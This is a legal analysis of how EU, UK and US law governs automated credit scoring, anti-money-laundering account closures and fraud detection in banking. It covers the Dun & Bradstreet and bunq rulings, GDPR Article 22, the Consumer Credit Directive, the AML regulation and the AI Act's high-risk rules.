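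CK sued again, and Vienna's administrative court saw clear signs that the agency's account was untrue. The information it had sent her, including a score, indicated very good credit standing, but the profile behind the refusal indicated the opposite. An expert appointed by the court thought CK should receive the data the agency had used (such as her date of birth, address and sex), the formula, the value assigned to her for each factor, and the ranges within which different people got the same value. The expert thought the agency should also list the scores it had calculated by the same rule in the six months before and after hers, so that she could check this information.

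In *Dun & Bradstreet Austria* (2025), the CJEU gave CK more than the agency had offered, but not in the form the expert had proposed. The Court held that Article 15(1)(h) provides "a genuine right to an explanation" of the mechanism and its result. The company must describe the procedure and principles it actually applied, briefly and in plain language, so that the person can understand which of their data it used and how. Sending a complex formula or describing every step in detail does not meet this duty, because neither gives a concise, understandable explanation. A company may not refuse on the grounds that its system is too complicated to explain.

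The Court reasoned that people cannot properly use their Article 22 rights to put their point of view and contest a decision if they do not know why the company made it. The Court also suggested that the Vienna court might accept an explanation of how far different personal data would have changed the result, which is close to a counterfactual explanation.

An invented scorecard shows what that might look like. An agency starts everyone at 400 points, adds 2 for each year of age, deducts 80 for an address in a district with many unpaid debts and deducts 30 for a move within the past year. The phone company accepts customers with at least 420 points. A 35-year-old who has just moved to such a district gets 400 + 70 − 80 − 30 = 360, and the company refuses her. An adequate explanation might run as follows:

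> We used your age, your address and the date of your last move. Your address lowered your score the most. With an address in another district you would have scored 440 and passed. Without the recent move you would have scored 390 and still failed.

She is unlikely to move house to get a phone contract, but she can check that the agency has the right address, tell a reviewer that she has never missed a payment, or argue that her neighbours' debts are a poor reason to refuse her. The formula for this scorecard would also have been readable. For a model that adds up hundreds of decision trees, the formula would be useless to almost anyone, but a four-sentence explanation would be no harder to follow.

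The requirement to explain what the company "actually applied" could be difficult for banks that use black-box models. Rudin objected that post hoc explanations sometimes misdescribe the model, and a letter that named a factor the model had not used would be unlikely to meet the Court's test. Counterfactuals are safer in this respect because the bank can run the altered data through the real model and see whether the answer changes. They can still mislead by omission, since many changes may reverse the same refusal and the bank chooses which to mention. The Court did not require interpretable models, and it left national courts to judge whether a particular explanation is good enough.

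The CJEU separately addressed the conflict between the favourable result the agency had sent CK and the profile it had produced for the phone operator. If the agency had withheld that profile, CK could obtain it through her general right of access to her data. The agency would also have to explain why the two differed.

### Who decides what is a trade secret

Austrian law denied people access to their data, as a rule, where access would compromise a business or trade secret. The CJEU held that the GDPR does not allow such a provision, because it sets the outcome in advance when authorities and courts must weigh the interests case by case. A company that believes an explanation would reveal a trade secret, or other people's personal data, must give the information to the data protection authority or the court, which then decides how much the person may see. The GDPR's preamble states that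 access should not harm trade secrets, but that this must not lead to a refusal of all information.

SCHUFA had decided for itself what to tell OQ. A credit agency that wants to withhold information now has to persuade a regulator or a judge, whose staff must keep what they learn confidential. Many disputes should never reach that stage, because a useful explanation reveals little confidential information. For example, a competitor could not rebuild the scorecard above from the letter. The Court did not discuss fraud models, where a full explanation could also help thieves.

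The procedure is also slow. CK won in the Austrian court in October 2019 and was still litigating more than five years later, when the CJEU ruled in February 2025. Few people would litigate for that long over a €10 phone contract, so the right depends heavily on regulators to enforce it. The EU's AI Act creates a separate right to an explanation of certain decisions.

### Fines in Hamburg and Berlin

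On 30 September 2025 Hamburg's data protection commissioner announced a fine of €492,000 against an unnamed financial company. According to the commissioner's interim report on its fines, *Zwischenbilanz 2025* (HmbBfDI, 2025), the company's software had refused credit card applications from several customers with good credit, without any human involvement. When the customers asked for reasons, the company did not give them enough information. The commissioner reduced the fine considerably because the company later worked hard to improve its procedures and cooperated fully. The company accepted the fine.

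The commissioner, Thomas Fuchs, said that an organisation whose software makes decisions about people must be able to explain the main reasons to them in terms they can understand. The HmbBfDI faulted the company's answers but not its use of automation, and did not say why the software had turned down creditworthy people. A bank could read the case as allowing it to keep refusing people automatically as long as it explains the refusals better.

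IAPP's *Berlin DPA fines bank over automated decision making* reports that Berlin's commissioner had earlier fined an unnamed bank €300,000 over the automated refusal of a single card application. That fine was also for a lack of transparency. Both fines are small for a large bank and far below the GDPR's maximum for breaches of people's rights, which is €20 million or 4% of worldwide turnover, whichever is higher. The fine in the Hamburg card case, though, made up almost two-thirds of the €775,000 in fines that Hamburg's commissioner had imposed in 2025 by the end of September.

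### A right to human review of consumer loans

The EU's Consumer Credit Directive of 2023 lets borrowers request human intervention from the lender whenever the assessment of their creditworthiness *involves* automated processing of personal data. This right applies even if an employee took part in the decision, which a lender could use to argue that the decision was not *solely* automated and so falls outside Article 22. Borrowers can get a clear explanation of the assessment, including the logic and risks of the automated processing, give their own view, and have both the assessment and the lending decision reviewed.

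A lender that refuses an application must also tell the consumer without delay, and must mention any automated processing and the right to a human assessment.

The directive covers most consumer loans up to €100,000, including many buy-now-pay-later products, but not mortgages. It has applied since 20 November 2026. A directive takes effect mainly through national laws, which member states had to pass a year earlier. Where a country has not yet passed them, a borrower generally cannot enforce the directive directly against a private bank.

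It does not require anyone to examine an application before the lender refuses it, or specify how thorough a later review must be. Borrowers have to ask for the review, and many will try another lender instead. An employee who sees only the score and the refusal will probably reach the same decision.

### The attempt to rewrite Article 22

On 19 November 2025 the European Commission proposed the Digital Omnibus, a package of changes to EU data laws. Its draft of Article 22 replaced the right not to be subject to a solely automated decision with a list of the cases in which a company may take one. The list kept the three existing exceptions but added to the first that automation could be necessary for a contract regardless of whether a person could have taken the decision instead.

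The new structure would probably have changed little, because the CJEU already treats the article as a prohibition with exceptions. The Commission's addition mattered more, because it would have removed a doubt about the contract exception while keeping the customer's right to human intervention afterwards. Under the 2018 guidelines, automation is not necessary if a less intrusive method would be just as effective. An online lender could always pay for more loan officers, so it can never be quite sure that the exception covers it.

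The argument against the amendment is that a company can describe almost any automated step as necessary for a contract if it doesn't have to consider a human alternative. The prohibition would then do little for a bank's own customers. *The Digital Omnibus*, from the digital rights network EDRi, describes the change as weakening one of the GDPR's key safeguards against harmful automated decisions. The campaign group Liberties cited the Dutch benefits scandal, in which the tax authority wrongly accused thousands of parents of fraud, partly with the help of automated risk scores. The scandal is a good reason to fear automated accusations, but it is a weaker argument against this amendment, because a tax authority has no contract with the families it investigates and the wider contract exception would not have helped it.

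The member states' governments, which negotiate in the Council of the EU, seem to have dropped the idea early. EDRi's *Assessment of the first draft* (2026) found that the changes to Article 22's structure appeared to be missing from the Council's first compromise text. In June, the Council of the EU's *Omnibus VII (Digital)* (2026), a note from the country chairing the talks, listed 17 ways the compromise would simplify data protection and cookie rules. None of them concerned automated decisions. The note argued that simplification should not mean revising the GDPR's core principles, and many governments complained that the Commission had not assessed the impact of its proposals.

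The governments agreed their negotiating position on 21 October 2026, in document ST 14756/2026. White's *EU member states finalize negotiating stance on Digital Omnibus* reports changes on AI training, pseudonymised data, cookies and security incidents. It mentions no changes to Article 22, so the Council has probably left the substance of that provision alone. Rudl's *Mehr KI-Training, weniger Datenschutz* (2026) reports that Germany, Austria and Estonia voted against the position, but the German objections it describes concerned cookies and the missing impact assessment.

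Some businesses wanted bolder reform. The Swedish business confederation, Svenskt Näringsliv, complained in *Rådet backar från förenkling av GDPR-regler* that the package as a whole had moved in entirely the wrong direction. Dropping the amendment also leaves a real problem unsolved, because lenders are still uncertain about what is "necessary".

None of this is law yet. Rijo's *EU Council agrees 4-month cookie re-ask wait for Digital Omnibus talks* (2026) explains that negotiations cannot start until the European Parliament has a position, and members have tabled more than 1,000 amendments. Rudl expects that position in February 2027. MLex's *Data intermediation, Data Act expanded in EU lawmakers' Digital Omnibus draft report* (2026) reports that a joint draft from two parliamentary committees largely keeps an earlier draft's safeguards on automated decisions. The present Article 22 applies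 until Parliament and the Council agree.

### Britain's looser rule

Britain kept the GDPR after leaving the EU but replaced its version of Article 22 in February 2026, when the relevant rules in the Data (Use and Access) Act 2025 took effect. Under the new rules, companies no longer need one of the three exceptions for most solely automated decisions. They can rely on the ordinary grounds for using personal data, including their own legitimate interests unless the person's interests outweigh them. Decisions that use sensitive data still face tighter limits.

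The Act lists "recognised" legitimate interests, including the prevention of crime, for which companies can skip the usual balancing test. But a company cannot use that list to justify a solely automated decision with serious effects. A British bank that freezes accounts automatically must therefore find another legal ground, and if it chooses ordinary legitimate interests, it must weigh the customer's interests against its own.

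| | GDPR Article 22 | Consumer Credit Directive | UK rule since 2026 |
|---|---|---|---|
| Which decisions? | Solely automated, with serious effects | Consumer loans where the credit assessment involves automated processing | Solely automated, with serious effects |
| May the company automate? | Only under one of three exceptions | No separate ban | Generally yes, with limits on sensitive data |
| Can the customer get a person to look at the case? | Yes, on request | Yes, on request | Yes, on request |

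British and EU rules give a borrower refused by an online lender much the same protection. When such a decision is solely automated, British companies must tell the person about it and let them respond, obtain human intervention and contest the result. The Act describes a solely automated decision as one without meaningful human involvement, so a token reviewer does not exempt a company in Britain either. Ministers can issue regulations on what counts as meaningful.

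The two systems differ more for companies that have no contract with the people they score. In the EU, a credit agency whose scores count as decisions may well need a national law or the borrower's explicit consent. In Britain it could rely on legitimate interests, and its scores might not count as decisions. The CJEU decided the SCHUFA case after Brexit, so British courts may take the judgment into account but do not have to follow it.

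## Refusing or closing accounts over money-laundering risk: the bunq judgment and the EU regulation of 2024

EU borrowers who are refused a loan can ask for reasons and for a person to review the decision. Customers whose bank closes their account over money-laundering risk are in a weaker position, because anti-money-laundering (AML) law pushes the bank to close the account and then restricts what it may tell them. In 2022, the Dutch online bank bunq won the main point in a dispute with its supervisor over how far it could use software to do the checking. From 10 July 2027, an EU regulation will let banks automate many AML decisions only if a person plays a meaningful part in them.

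### Why banks drop customers they find risky

A bank must identify its customers, understand what they want the account for and monitor their transactions. If it cannot complete these checks, Article 21 of *Regulation (EU) 2024/1624* (2024) requires it to refuse the customer or end the relationship, and to consider reporting them to the national financial intelligence unit, which analyses such reports. Dutch banks already have a similar duty, according to the Dutch finance ministry (Ministerie van Financiën), though the customer can challenge the decision in court. People can therefore lose an account without anyone suspecting them of a crime, for instance because they have no paperwork for a cash gift they received years ago.

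A bank may be allowed to close an account even if the customer has answered its questions. In a case against Rabobank, Kifid (2025), the Dutch complaints body for financial services, accepted that the customer had responded to the bank's requests but found the answers inadequate and let the closure stand.

Where a bank does have a choice, closing the account is often cheaper than keeping it. The regulation requires banks to update their information on higher-risk customers at least once a year, and on everyone else at least every five years. Suppose an update takes two hours of staff time at €50 an hour, and a basic account earns the bank €60 a year. Updates for an ordinary customer then cost €20 a year, which leaves a profit of €40. Updates for a higher-risk customer cost €100 a year, so the bank loses €40, not counting the cost of investigating alerts.

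The penalties also give banks a reason to close accounts. A supervisor can fine a bank heavily for keeping a money launderer, but a bank that drops an honest customer usually loses only that customer's business. Dropping customers, or avoiding whole groups of them, to escape this risk is called de-risking. The regulation also protects banks from liability for reports made in good faith, even if no crime took place.

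In a ministerial letter to the Tweede Kamer, the lower house of parliament, the Dutch government called the needless refusal and exclusion of customers an unwanted side effect of banks' role as gatekeepers. It said De Nederlandsche Bank (DNB), the central bank and supervisor, would pay more attention to whether banks allow lighter checks where the risk is low. Banks are also not entirely free to choose their customers. According to answers to questions in the Tweede Kamer, a special duty of care limits their freedom of contract because people need a bank account to take part in society.

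### bunq's regular user

bunq did not ask each new retail customer what the account was for. It gave them a "regular user profile", which it had built by analysing customer data with the help of artificial intelligence. The law firm Allen & Overy gives examples of the profile's limits in Allen & Overy's *Bunq decision leaves room for financial institutions to tailor Customer Due Diligence*: an age between 18 and 60, up to 150 payments a month and a balance of at most €10,000. Most of bunq's customers fell within them.

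bunq assumed that a customer who fitted the profile posed a low risk and kept checking whether they still fitted it. If they no longer did, it asked them questions and changed the profile if necessary, according to another law firm's account, Bird & Bird's *New technologies in customer due diligence and transaction monitoring*. A student with 40 payments a month and €900 in her account would hear nothing. If €30,000 arrived, bunq would ask about it, and she might reply that her grandmother had left it to her. A 65-year-old would fall outside the example limits because of age alone, however ordinary their payments.

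DNB objected that bunq assumed what an account was for instead of investigating it, and found out only after the customer had started using it. DNB also argued that bunq could not recognise unusual transactions if all its retail customers started with the same profile. In 2019 it issued a formal instruction telling bunq how to proceed.

bunq took its supervisor, De Nederlandsche Bank (DNB), to court, which banks seldom do. The case reached the Trade and Industry Appeals Tribunal, the highest Dutch court for such disputes. bunq (2022) described DNB's approach to money laundering as antiquated and ineffective.

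### What the tribunal decided

On 18 October 2022, the tribunal held that Dutch law requires a bank to establish the purpose and intended nature of the relationship so that it can assess the risk, but does not prescribe a method. A bank could therefore rely on a reasoned assumption based on data, without asking each customer a specific question. DNB's criticism of the monitoring depended on its objection to the profiles, so that criticism failed too. The tribunal also allowed bunq to update its files on business customers from information it already held.

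bunq lost on other points. DNB's *Response to Tribunal ruling in bunq case* (2022) lists three breaches that the tribunal upheld. They concerned investigating the source of customers' money, identifying the people who ultimately own or control a corporate customer, and making extra checks on politically exposed persons, such as senior politicians. Allen & Overy mention only the first and third. The judgment thus gave banks room to choose how to meet a broadly worded duty, but using software did not excuse bunq from the more specific ones.

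The tribunal did not decide how well bunq's profiles identified launderers or how many honest customers they flagged. DNB noted that some of its allegations had failed because they were not sufficiently substantiated, but this does not show that the system worked well. Because the dispute was between a bank and its supervisor, it also did not settle what explanation bunq owed a customer whose account it blocked or closed.

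A bank that asks customers little at the start depends heavily on how it follows up alerts. In May 2025, DNB fined bunq €2.6 million because it had not sufficiently followed up alerts in four high-risk customer files between January 2021 and May 2022, according to Payment Expert's *DNB fines bunq $3 million for AML monitoring failures* (2025). The four files cannot show how often bunq failed across all its customers, and the failures happened before the tribunal's ruling. According to DNB's *Fine for bunq BV for insufficient customer due diligence*, the bank has since completed a repair programme. DNB rejected bunq's objection in October 2025, and bunq appealed to the courts the following month.

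### A customer asks for the logic

The bank bunq investigated a customer named De Winter, asked him for documents and blocked his accounts, then lifted the block after reviewing what he sent. He believed an algorithm had classified his risk and demanded to see its logic.

Computable, a Dutch IT magazine, reports that the court rejected De Winter's claim. It found that an employee had decided to start the investigation and that people had carried out every later step. One step was a mistake, because bunq had blocked the accounts too early. De Winter said he would appeal.

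The case shows the limits of the GDPR's Article 22, which applies only to solely automated decisions. If an employee opens the investigation, the customer may lose the right to learn how the software flagged them, even though the employee might never have looked at the file without it. Human involvement meant that bunq did not have to explain its system, but it did not prevent the bank from blocking De Winter prematurely.

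### Article 76(5): data, people and reasons

Article 76(5) of the new regulation deals with this differently. It allows decisions that result from automated processes, including profiling and AI systems, only if three conditions are all met. A bank therefore cannot avoid explaining a decision by showing that an employee took part in it.

The first condition is that the system may process only data that the bank obtained under the regulation's chapter on customer checks. That covers a customer's identity, occupation and source of funds, as well as transactions, because the chapter includes ongoing monitoring. The condition should exclude, for example, browsing data that the bank collected for marketing.

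The limit could cause problems in practice. The duty to report suspicions is in another chapter, so on a literal reading a bank could not feed its past reports into a model, although developers often need them as examples of suspicious behaviour. The rules on partnerships in which banks exchange customer information are also in a separate chapter. They require a bank to assess the information it receives before acting on it, and allow it to share AI-generated information only if the process had adequate human oversight.

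The second condition requires "meaningful human intervention to ensure the accuracy and appropriateness of such a decision". It covers decisions to:

- take on or refuse a customer, or keep or drop an existing one;
- carry out or refuse an occasional transaction, meaning one for somebody without a continuing relationship with the bank;
- increase or reduce the checks on a customer.

Under the GDPR, a bank with a valid exception can refuse people automatically and offer human review afterwards to those who ask, but Article 76(5) does not make human intervention depend on a request. A review that only a few customers ask for could hardly ensure that the other decisions were accurate, so the natural reading is that a person must act before the decision takes effect.

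The requirement for human intervention applies to accepting customers as well as refusing them. An online bank that uses AI to accept 10,000 new customers a week would need a person to take part in each acceptance. At five minutes each, that is about 833 hours a week, or 21 full-time employees. At 30 seconds each, two employees could barely manage it, and it is doubtful that their involvement would be "meaningful", a term the regulation does not define. Banks may argue that it is enough for employees to set the criteria and check samples, although the regulation refers to "any decision".

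bunq's approach could survive in part. The regulation's preamble says that banks may rely on adequate assumptions about the purpose of an account where the risk is low. But a bank must base the extent of its checks on an individual analysis of the customer, and if software reduces those checks, a person has to be involved.

The list does not cover holding or blocking a payment by an existing customer, since an occasional transaction takes place outside a continuing relationship. It also omits raising an alert. A temporary freeze like De Winter's may therefore fall outside the second condition, unless a court treats it as a refusal to maintain the relationship. In the presentation *Automated AML Compliance and AI*, Tosza (2025), a law professor at the University of Luxembourg, criticises the lack of human oversight, explanation and appeal for decisions made in transaction monitoring. That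 criticism is too broad for account closures, which Article 76(5) covers, but it is fair for the measures the article leaves out.

The third condition gives the customer the right to an explanation of the decision and the right to challenge it, except in relation to a report of suspicion. The article sets no deadline and does not specify who should hear the challenge. The third condition refers only to "the customer", but the second uses the same word for people the bank refuses to take on, so these rights should also cover rejected applicants.

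Article 18 forbids banks from outsourcing the decision to accept a customer, the decision on a customer's risk profile or the approval of the criteria for detecting suspicious transactions. A bank can still buy software from a vendor, but if it simply adopts the vendor's risk rating for every customer, it may struggle to show that it made these decisions itself.

### Explaining a closure without alerting a suspect

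Article 73 forbids a bank to tell a customer that it has reported them or is going to. The bank also may not disclose that it is assessing or has assessed their transactions for suspicion, or that a money-laundering analysis is under way or may follow. The ban is meant to stop launderers who learn of a report from moving the money before the authorities freeze it. The European Union also wants to protect innocent people, because news of a report may damage their reputation even though a suspicious transaction does not prove a crime.

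The two articles seem to conflict in some cases. Article 76(5) withholds an explanation only "in relation to a report", while Article 73 also keeps the assessment secret. Suppose software flags an account and an analyst assesses it and decides not to report it, but the bank closes it anyway because it considers the customer too risky. Without a report, the customer seems entitled to an explanation, yet the bank may not reveal that the assessment took place.

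The bank can often avoid this problem by explaining the facts and leaving out the procedure. For example, it can write "We could not establish where the €18,000 you received in March came from", which shows the customer what to dispute without mentioning an assessment. This works best for incomplete checks, where the bank has usually already asked the customer about the money, and works badly if the problem is a pattern of payments that the customer does not know the bank has noticed.

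A bank can also reveal that it has reported a customer by giving no reason for closing the account. If a bank closes 1,000 accounts, explains 970 of the closures in detail and says nothing about the other 30, which it has reported, those 30 customers can guess why. The bank could prevent this by giving all 1,000 customers the same vague sentence about its "risk policy", but then 970 people would lose a useful explanation to protect 30 investigations. It would be better to give every customer a truthful reason that does not depend on the report, such as a missing document, but there will not always be one.

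Banks already use the secrecy rule in disputes. bunq closed one customer's account immediately over unusual activity and cited the Dutch version of the rule when the customer asked why. Kifid (2025) partly upheld the customer's claim in a non-binding opinion, so citing the rule does not guarantee that a bank will win. Kifid (2026) accepted that bunq could close another account over crypto investments and signs of improper use.

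Supervisors can see records that customers cannot. A bank must record its grounds for refusing or dropping a customer, and must keep its assessments of suspicious activity for five years whether or not they led to a report. The article that bans disclosure makes an exception for supervisory authorities but does not mention complaints bodies or civil courts. A supervisor could use these records to find a bank that routinely closes accounts on weak evidence, but that would do little to help a customer who needs an account urgently.

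Secrecy also makes the systems harder to improve. As Tosza points out, financial intelligence units do not have to tell a bank whether a report was right, and usually give only general feedback once a year. One purpose of this secrecy is to protect the presumption of innocence, because a bank that heard of an investigation might close the account before any court had ruled. But without specific feedback, developers train models on reports that may have been wrong, and the analysts who review the alerts seldom learn of their mistakes.

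### Discrimination in money-laundering checks

Dutch Muslims and people with foreign-sounding names have complained that banks question ordinary transfers and donations that they would not question from other customers. The Dutch Ministry of Finance welcomed DNB's plan to give banks more room to use machine learning in rating customers and monitoring transactions, but said banks must guard against discrimination and protect privacy and transparency. Complaints alone cannot show how much more often a bank flags one group than another, or whether a difference in risk justifies the disparity.

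A bank can treat a group much worse without using religion or origin. Suppose its software flags customers who send money to countries the bank considers high-risk. Of 1,000 customers with family in those countries, 300 send money there, compared with 90 of 9,000 other customers. If 1% of the flagged customers in each group are really suspicious, the alerts are equally accurate for both groups. Yet about 30% of the honest customers in the first group face questions, compared with 1% in the second.

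Article 76(2) of the regulation addresses only part of this problem, because it covers the GDPR's sensitive categories of data, such as ethnic origin, religion and health. Banks may process such data for AML purposes only where strictly necessary. They must tell customers that they may process such data, use accurate data from reliable sources and keep the data secure. They must also avoid any decision that would produce biased and discriminatory results "on the basis of those data".

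That final phrase narrows the ban. The regulation requires banks to record a customer's nationality and place of birth. Neither is on the GDPR's list of sensitive data, though both can reveal much about ethnic origin. A model that relied on them, or on payments abroad, might therefore fall outside Article 76(2). A court could interpret sensitive data more broadly, as the CJEU did in 2022 when it treated the name of a person's partner as sensitive because it could reveal that person's sexual orientation. General discrimination law also still applies.

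Human review may not remove the disparity. Even if an analyst clears every honest customer in the example, the first group still has to answer 297 sets of questions, while the second group, which is nine times as large, has to answer only 89. The bank would have to change what triggers an alert or settle more alerts without contacting the customer.

### Account closures in Britain and the United States

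Britain changed its rules after a political row in 2023, when the private bank Coutts closed the politician Nigel Farage's accounts and it emerged that staff had discussed his views in an internal file. For contracts made since 28 April 2026, banks and payment firms that close a payment account must generally give 90 days' notice, up from two months. They must also explain the decision in writing, in enough detail for the customer to understand it, and say how to complain. The previous rules still apply to older contracts.

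The British rule applies whether a person or a computer decided to close the account, so customers do not have to prove that software was involved. But it does not require anyone to review a risk score before the bank acts. It also exempts cases of suspected serious crime and cases where another law requires closure or forbids the bank to give reasons. A customer the bank suspects of laundering may therefore get neither the notice nor the explanation.

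In the US, by contrast, President Trump's executive order on "fair banking" of 7 August 2025 targets banks that refuse or drop customers because of their political or religious beliefs or their lawful business. The order directed federal regulators to stop pressuring banks over "reputation risk", the danger that a customer will embarrass the bank. It also directed them to look for banks that had refused or dropped customers on those grounds and to take action against them, including fines where appropriate.

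In December 2025, the OCC reported preliminary findings that between 2020 and 2023 the nine largest national banks had restricted services to some lawful industries, including oil and gas, firearms and crypto, or put them through extra review. These were written policies that managers had chosen, so the findings provide little information about errors in automated monitoring.

The order instructs government agencies and gives customers no right they can enforce in court. It does not require a bank to give notice of a closure, explain it or have a person review it. US law also prohibits banks from revealing that they have filed a suspicious activity report.

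| | EU regulation | UK rule | US order |
|---|---|---|---|
| Whom does it bind? | Banks and other firms with AML duties | Banks and payment firms | Federal agencies |
| Must the bank explain a closure? | Yes, if it resulted from an automated process, except in relation to a report | Yes, with exceptions for crime and secrecy | No |
| Must a person take part? | Yes, if the closure resulted from an automated process | No | No |
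| Where does it stand? | Applies from 10 July 2027 | Applies to contracts made since 28 April 2026 | Signed in August 2025, with agencies responsible for carrying it out |

A bank might close a restaurant owner's personal account because its software mistook her cash takings for laundering. In Britain, unless an exception applied, she would have three months to find another bank and would get a written reason that she could dispute. From July 2027, an EU bank would need a person to consider the closure first, and that person might notice that the cash came from a restaurant. The US order would help her only if the bank's real reason was her beliefs or her line of business. If the bank had misread her deposits, she would have to rely on other law, such as the ban on unfair practices that the CFPB used against Wells Fargo.

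## Credit scoring and fraud detection under the EU AI Act

The AI Act, the EU's general law on artificial intelligence, classifies AI systems largely by their purpose. A system that assesses whether someone will repay a loan is "high-risk", so it is subject to requirements for testing, record-keeping and human oversight. These requirements were due to apply from August 2026, but the EU has postponed them to 2 December 2027. A system that looks for fraud is not high-risk, even if it stops someone from using the bank. Separately, from July 2027, EU anti-money-laundering law will require a person to take part when a bank uses software to close an account.

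### Why the Act treats credit and fraud scores differently

Annex III of the Act lists the purposes that make a system high-risk. Point 5(b) covers systems intended to evaluate a person's creditworthiness or establish their credit score, except those used to detect financial fraud.

Recital 58, in the Act's preamble, gives two reasons for classing credit scoring as high-risk. Credit scores determine whether people can get money, housing, electricity or a phone contract. Using them may also perpetuate past discrimination, for instance by ethnic origin, sex, disability or age.

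The recital gives no comparable reason for leaving out fraud detection. It states only that systems provided for by EU law to detect fraud in financial services should not count as high-risk. The likely reasoning is that EU law already requires banks to look for fraud, and that more duties would make this slower and more expensive. That does not show that fraud scores are less dangerous to honest customers.

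Fraud detection systems are often more dangerous than credit scoring systems. A refused borrower keeps her money and can try another lender, but a customer whose bank freezes her account cannot use it to pay her rent. Fraud detection may also discriminate, as the extra false alerts for older applicants in Feedzai's data suggest.

The European Commission's *Draft Commission guidelines on the classification of high-risk AI systems* (2026) count bank accounts and payment services among the services that people need to take part in society. An AI system used in these services must also do one of the things listed in Annex III to be high-risk. *Essential Services Spotlight*, by the law firm McCann FitzGerald, points out that the importance of the service is not enough. Software is high-risk if it refuses someone an account because she might not repay an overdraft, but not if it refuses her because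 her application resembles a fraudster's.

The Act is stricter about fraud detection in public benefits than in banking. One of the European Commission's examples of a high-risk system flags applications for sickness benefit as possibly fraudulent and passes them to a case handler. It is high-risk even though a person decides whether there was fraud, because a flag can lead to further scrutiny, delay, suspension or refusal. A bank's fraud flag can have the same effects, and a frozen account can leave someone who lives on sickness benefit as short of money as a suspended payment would.

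There are better arguments for the exemption than those in the recital. Fraudsters keep changing their methods, and banks must change their models in response. If the maker of a high-risk system changes it substantially in a way not planned for in the original compliance assessment, it must repeat the assessment, and customers could be exposed to a new scam in the meantime. Detailed explanations could also help fraudsters. Speed is a weaker argument, because the Act does not require a person to approve each output, so a high-risk system could still block a payment within seconds. Lighter duties, such as measuring false positives and keeping logs, might have addressed most of these concerns.

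Fraud systems must still comply with other laws, including the GDPR, which limits solely automated decisions. The AI Act would probably not have covered Bank of America's filter under any classification, because the Act's preamble excludes systems that only carry out rules written by people.

### How far the exemption reaches

The Commission published its draft guidelines on 19 May 2026 and took comments until 23 June, according to Data Protection Report's *Is my use case a high risk AI system* (2026). The Commission appears not to have published a final version by early December. Even the final guidelines will not be binding. The Commission acknowledges in the *Draft Guidelines on the classification on highrisk AI general principles* (2026) that only the EU's Court of Justice can interpret the Act authoritatively.

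Under the draft, the exemption applies only if fraud detection is the system's main intended purpose. A typical example is a tool that spots forged identity cards or altered payslips. DLA Piper (2026), another law firm, calls this a narrow interpretation. However, a fraud system stays exempt even if a lender uses its output to assess creditworthiness.

This makes it hard to classify a score used for both lending and fraud. Suppose an online lender uses one model to estimate the chance that a loan will go unpaid for any reason, and refuses everyone above 8%. One applicant gets 9%, made up of a 4% chance that she will run into financial trouble and a 5% chance that she is a fraudster who never meant to repay. This system is high-risk. The European Commission would classify any system that produces a credit score for access to loans as high-risk, whatever else it is for, although the maker would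 have to show compliance only for the credit purpose.

Now suppose the lender splits the model in two. The credit model gives the applicant 4%, so she passes. The fraud model gives her 5%, which is above the lender's 3% limit for fraud, so the lender still refuses the loan. The refusal now comes from the fraud model, which looks exempt.

Two passages in the draft could close this loophole. One defines creditworthiness as a person's ability *and willingness* to pay, and borrowing without intending to repay is an extreme case of unwillingness. The other treats linked systems as one if their joint output materially influences a decision, so that makers cannot avoid the rules by splitting a system up. But the draft does not reconcile this second passage with the exemption for fraud systems whose output feeds into a credit assessment. A lender can be fairly confident that a detector of forged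 payslips is exempt, but it would be risky to assume the same of a general "application fraud" score that relies on income and payment history.

AML monitoring falls outside point 5(b) because it does not assess whether a customer can repay a loan. The fraud exemption does not cover it, since the European Commission regards money laundering as separate from financial fraud and notes that other EU laws regulate it. If a bank's software flags a restaurant owner's cash takings as possible money laundering and the bank closes her account as a result, she must rely on Article 76 of the AML regulation, not the AI Act. However, the system may be high-risk if the bank also intends it to help set her overdraft limit, whereas a fraud detector used in the same way would stay exempt.

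| System | High-risk under the draft? |
|---|---|
| Credit score for a consumer loan or mortgage | Yes |
| One score for both default and fraud | Yes, for the credit purpose |
| Detector of forged payslips that informs a loan decision | No |
| AML monitoring alone | No |
| AML monitoring that also assesses creditworthiness | Possibly |
| Fraud flags on applications for public benefits | Yes |
| Credit score used only for holiday loans or premium credit cards | No |

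For credit scores, the AI Act is harder to avoid than Article 22 of the GDPR. Meaningful human involvement takes a decision outside Article 22, but a credit-scoring system stays high-risk under the Act because its purpose hasn't changed. The Act exempts some systems that perform only narrow or preparatory tasks, but never those that profile people, as credit-scoring systems do. It also covers a credit agency such as SCHUFA because of what its scores are for, so nobody has to prove how strongly lenders draw on them.

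### What the maker and the bank must do

The Act divides duties between providers and deployers. A provider develops a system and supplies it or puts it into service under its own name, and a deployer uses the system. A bank that buys a scoring model is a deployer, and a bank that builds its own is both provider and deployer.

The provider must manage the system's risks, examine its training data for bias, document its design and test its accuracy. The provider also assesses its own compliance, because biometric systems are the only ones in Annex III that may need an assessment by an outside body.

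Article 14 requires the provider to design the system so that people can oversee it effectively. Those overseeing it must be able to understand its abilities and limits, interpret its output, override or ignore that output, and stop the system. The design must also help them stay aware of automation bias, the tendency to rely too much on what a computer recommends. The bank must assign oversight to people with the necessary competence, training, authority and support.

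This does not mean that a person reviews every case. A bank could refuse 10,000 loan applications automatically while a trained employee monitored the overall results, ready to step in if refusals suddenly doubled. An applicant who wants a person to review her case has to rely on her rights under the GDPR or the Consumer Credit Directive. Awareness of automation bias may not be enough, since an employee can know about it and still follow nearly every score.

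The system must also record events automatically, so that the provider and the bank can trace how it worked. For a refused loan, a useful log would contain the model version, the inputs, the score and any change an employee made, though the Act does not specify these items for credit scoring. Logs must generally be kept for at least six months, and banks must store them with the records they keep under financial services law. Six months would have been too short for CK, whose dispute over an Austrian phone contract lasted more than five years.

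Before a bank first uses a credit-scoring system, it must assess the effects on people's fundamental rights. Most private companies have no such duty, but the Act singles out those that use credit scores, or risk scores for life and health insurance. The bank must set out:

- how, how often and for how long it will use the system;
- which groups it will affect and how it might harm them;
- who will oversee it, and what the bank will do if things go wrong, including how it will handle complaints.

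For example, a bank might find that its model rejects nearly all recent immigrants because they have no local credit history, and decide to have an employee check their rent payments instead. The bank must send the results to the authority that supervises it under the Act, but does not need the authority's approval.

### The right to an explanation

Article 86 gives people a right to an explanation when a decision based on a high-risk system's output has legal or similarly significant effects on them and they believe it harms their health, safety or fundamental rights. The bank must clearly explain the system's role in the decision and the decision's main elements.

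The right to an explanation under Article 86 applies only where EU law does not already provide it, which limits what it adds for borrowers. The GDPR, as the Court of Justice interpreted it in CK's case, already provides it for solely automated decisions, and the Consumer Credit Directive does so for most consumer loans. Article 86 matters most for mortgages, which the directive leaves out. If a loan officer refuses a mortgage after weighing a credit score alongside the applicant's income and the value of the house, the decision is probably not solely automated, but the applicant could still ask what part the score played.

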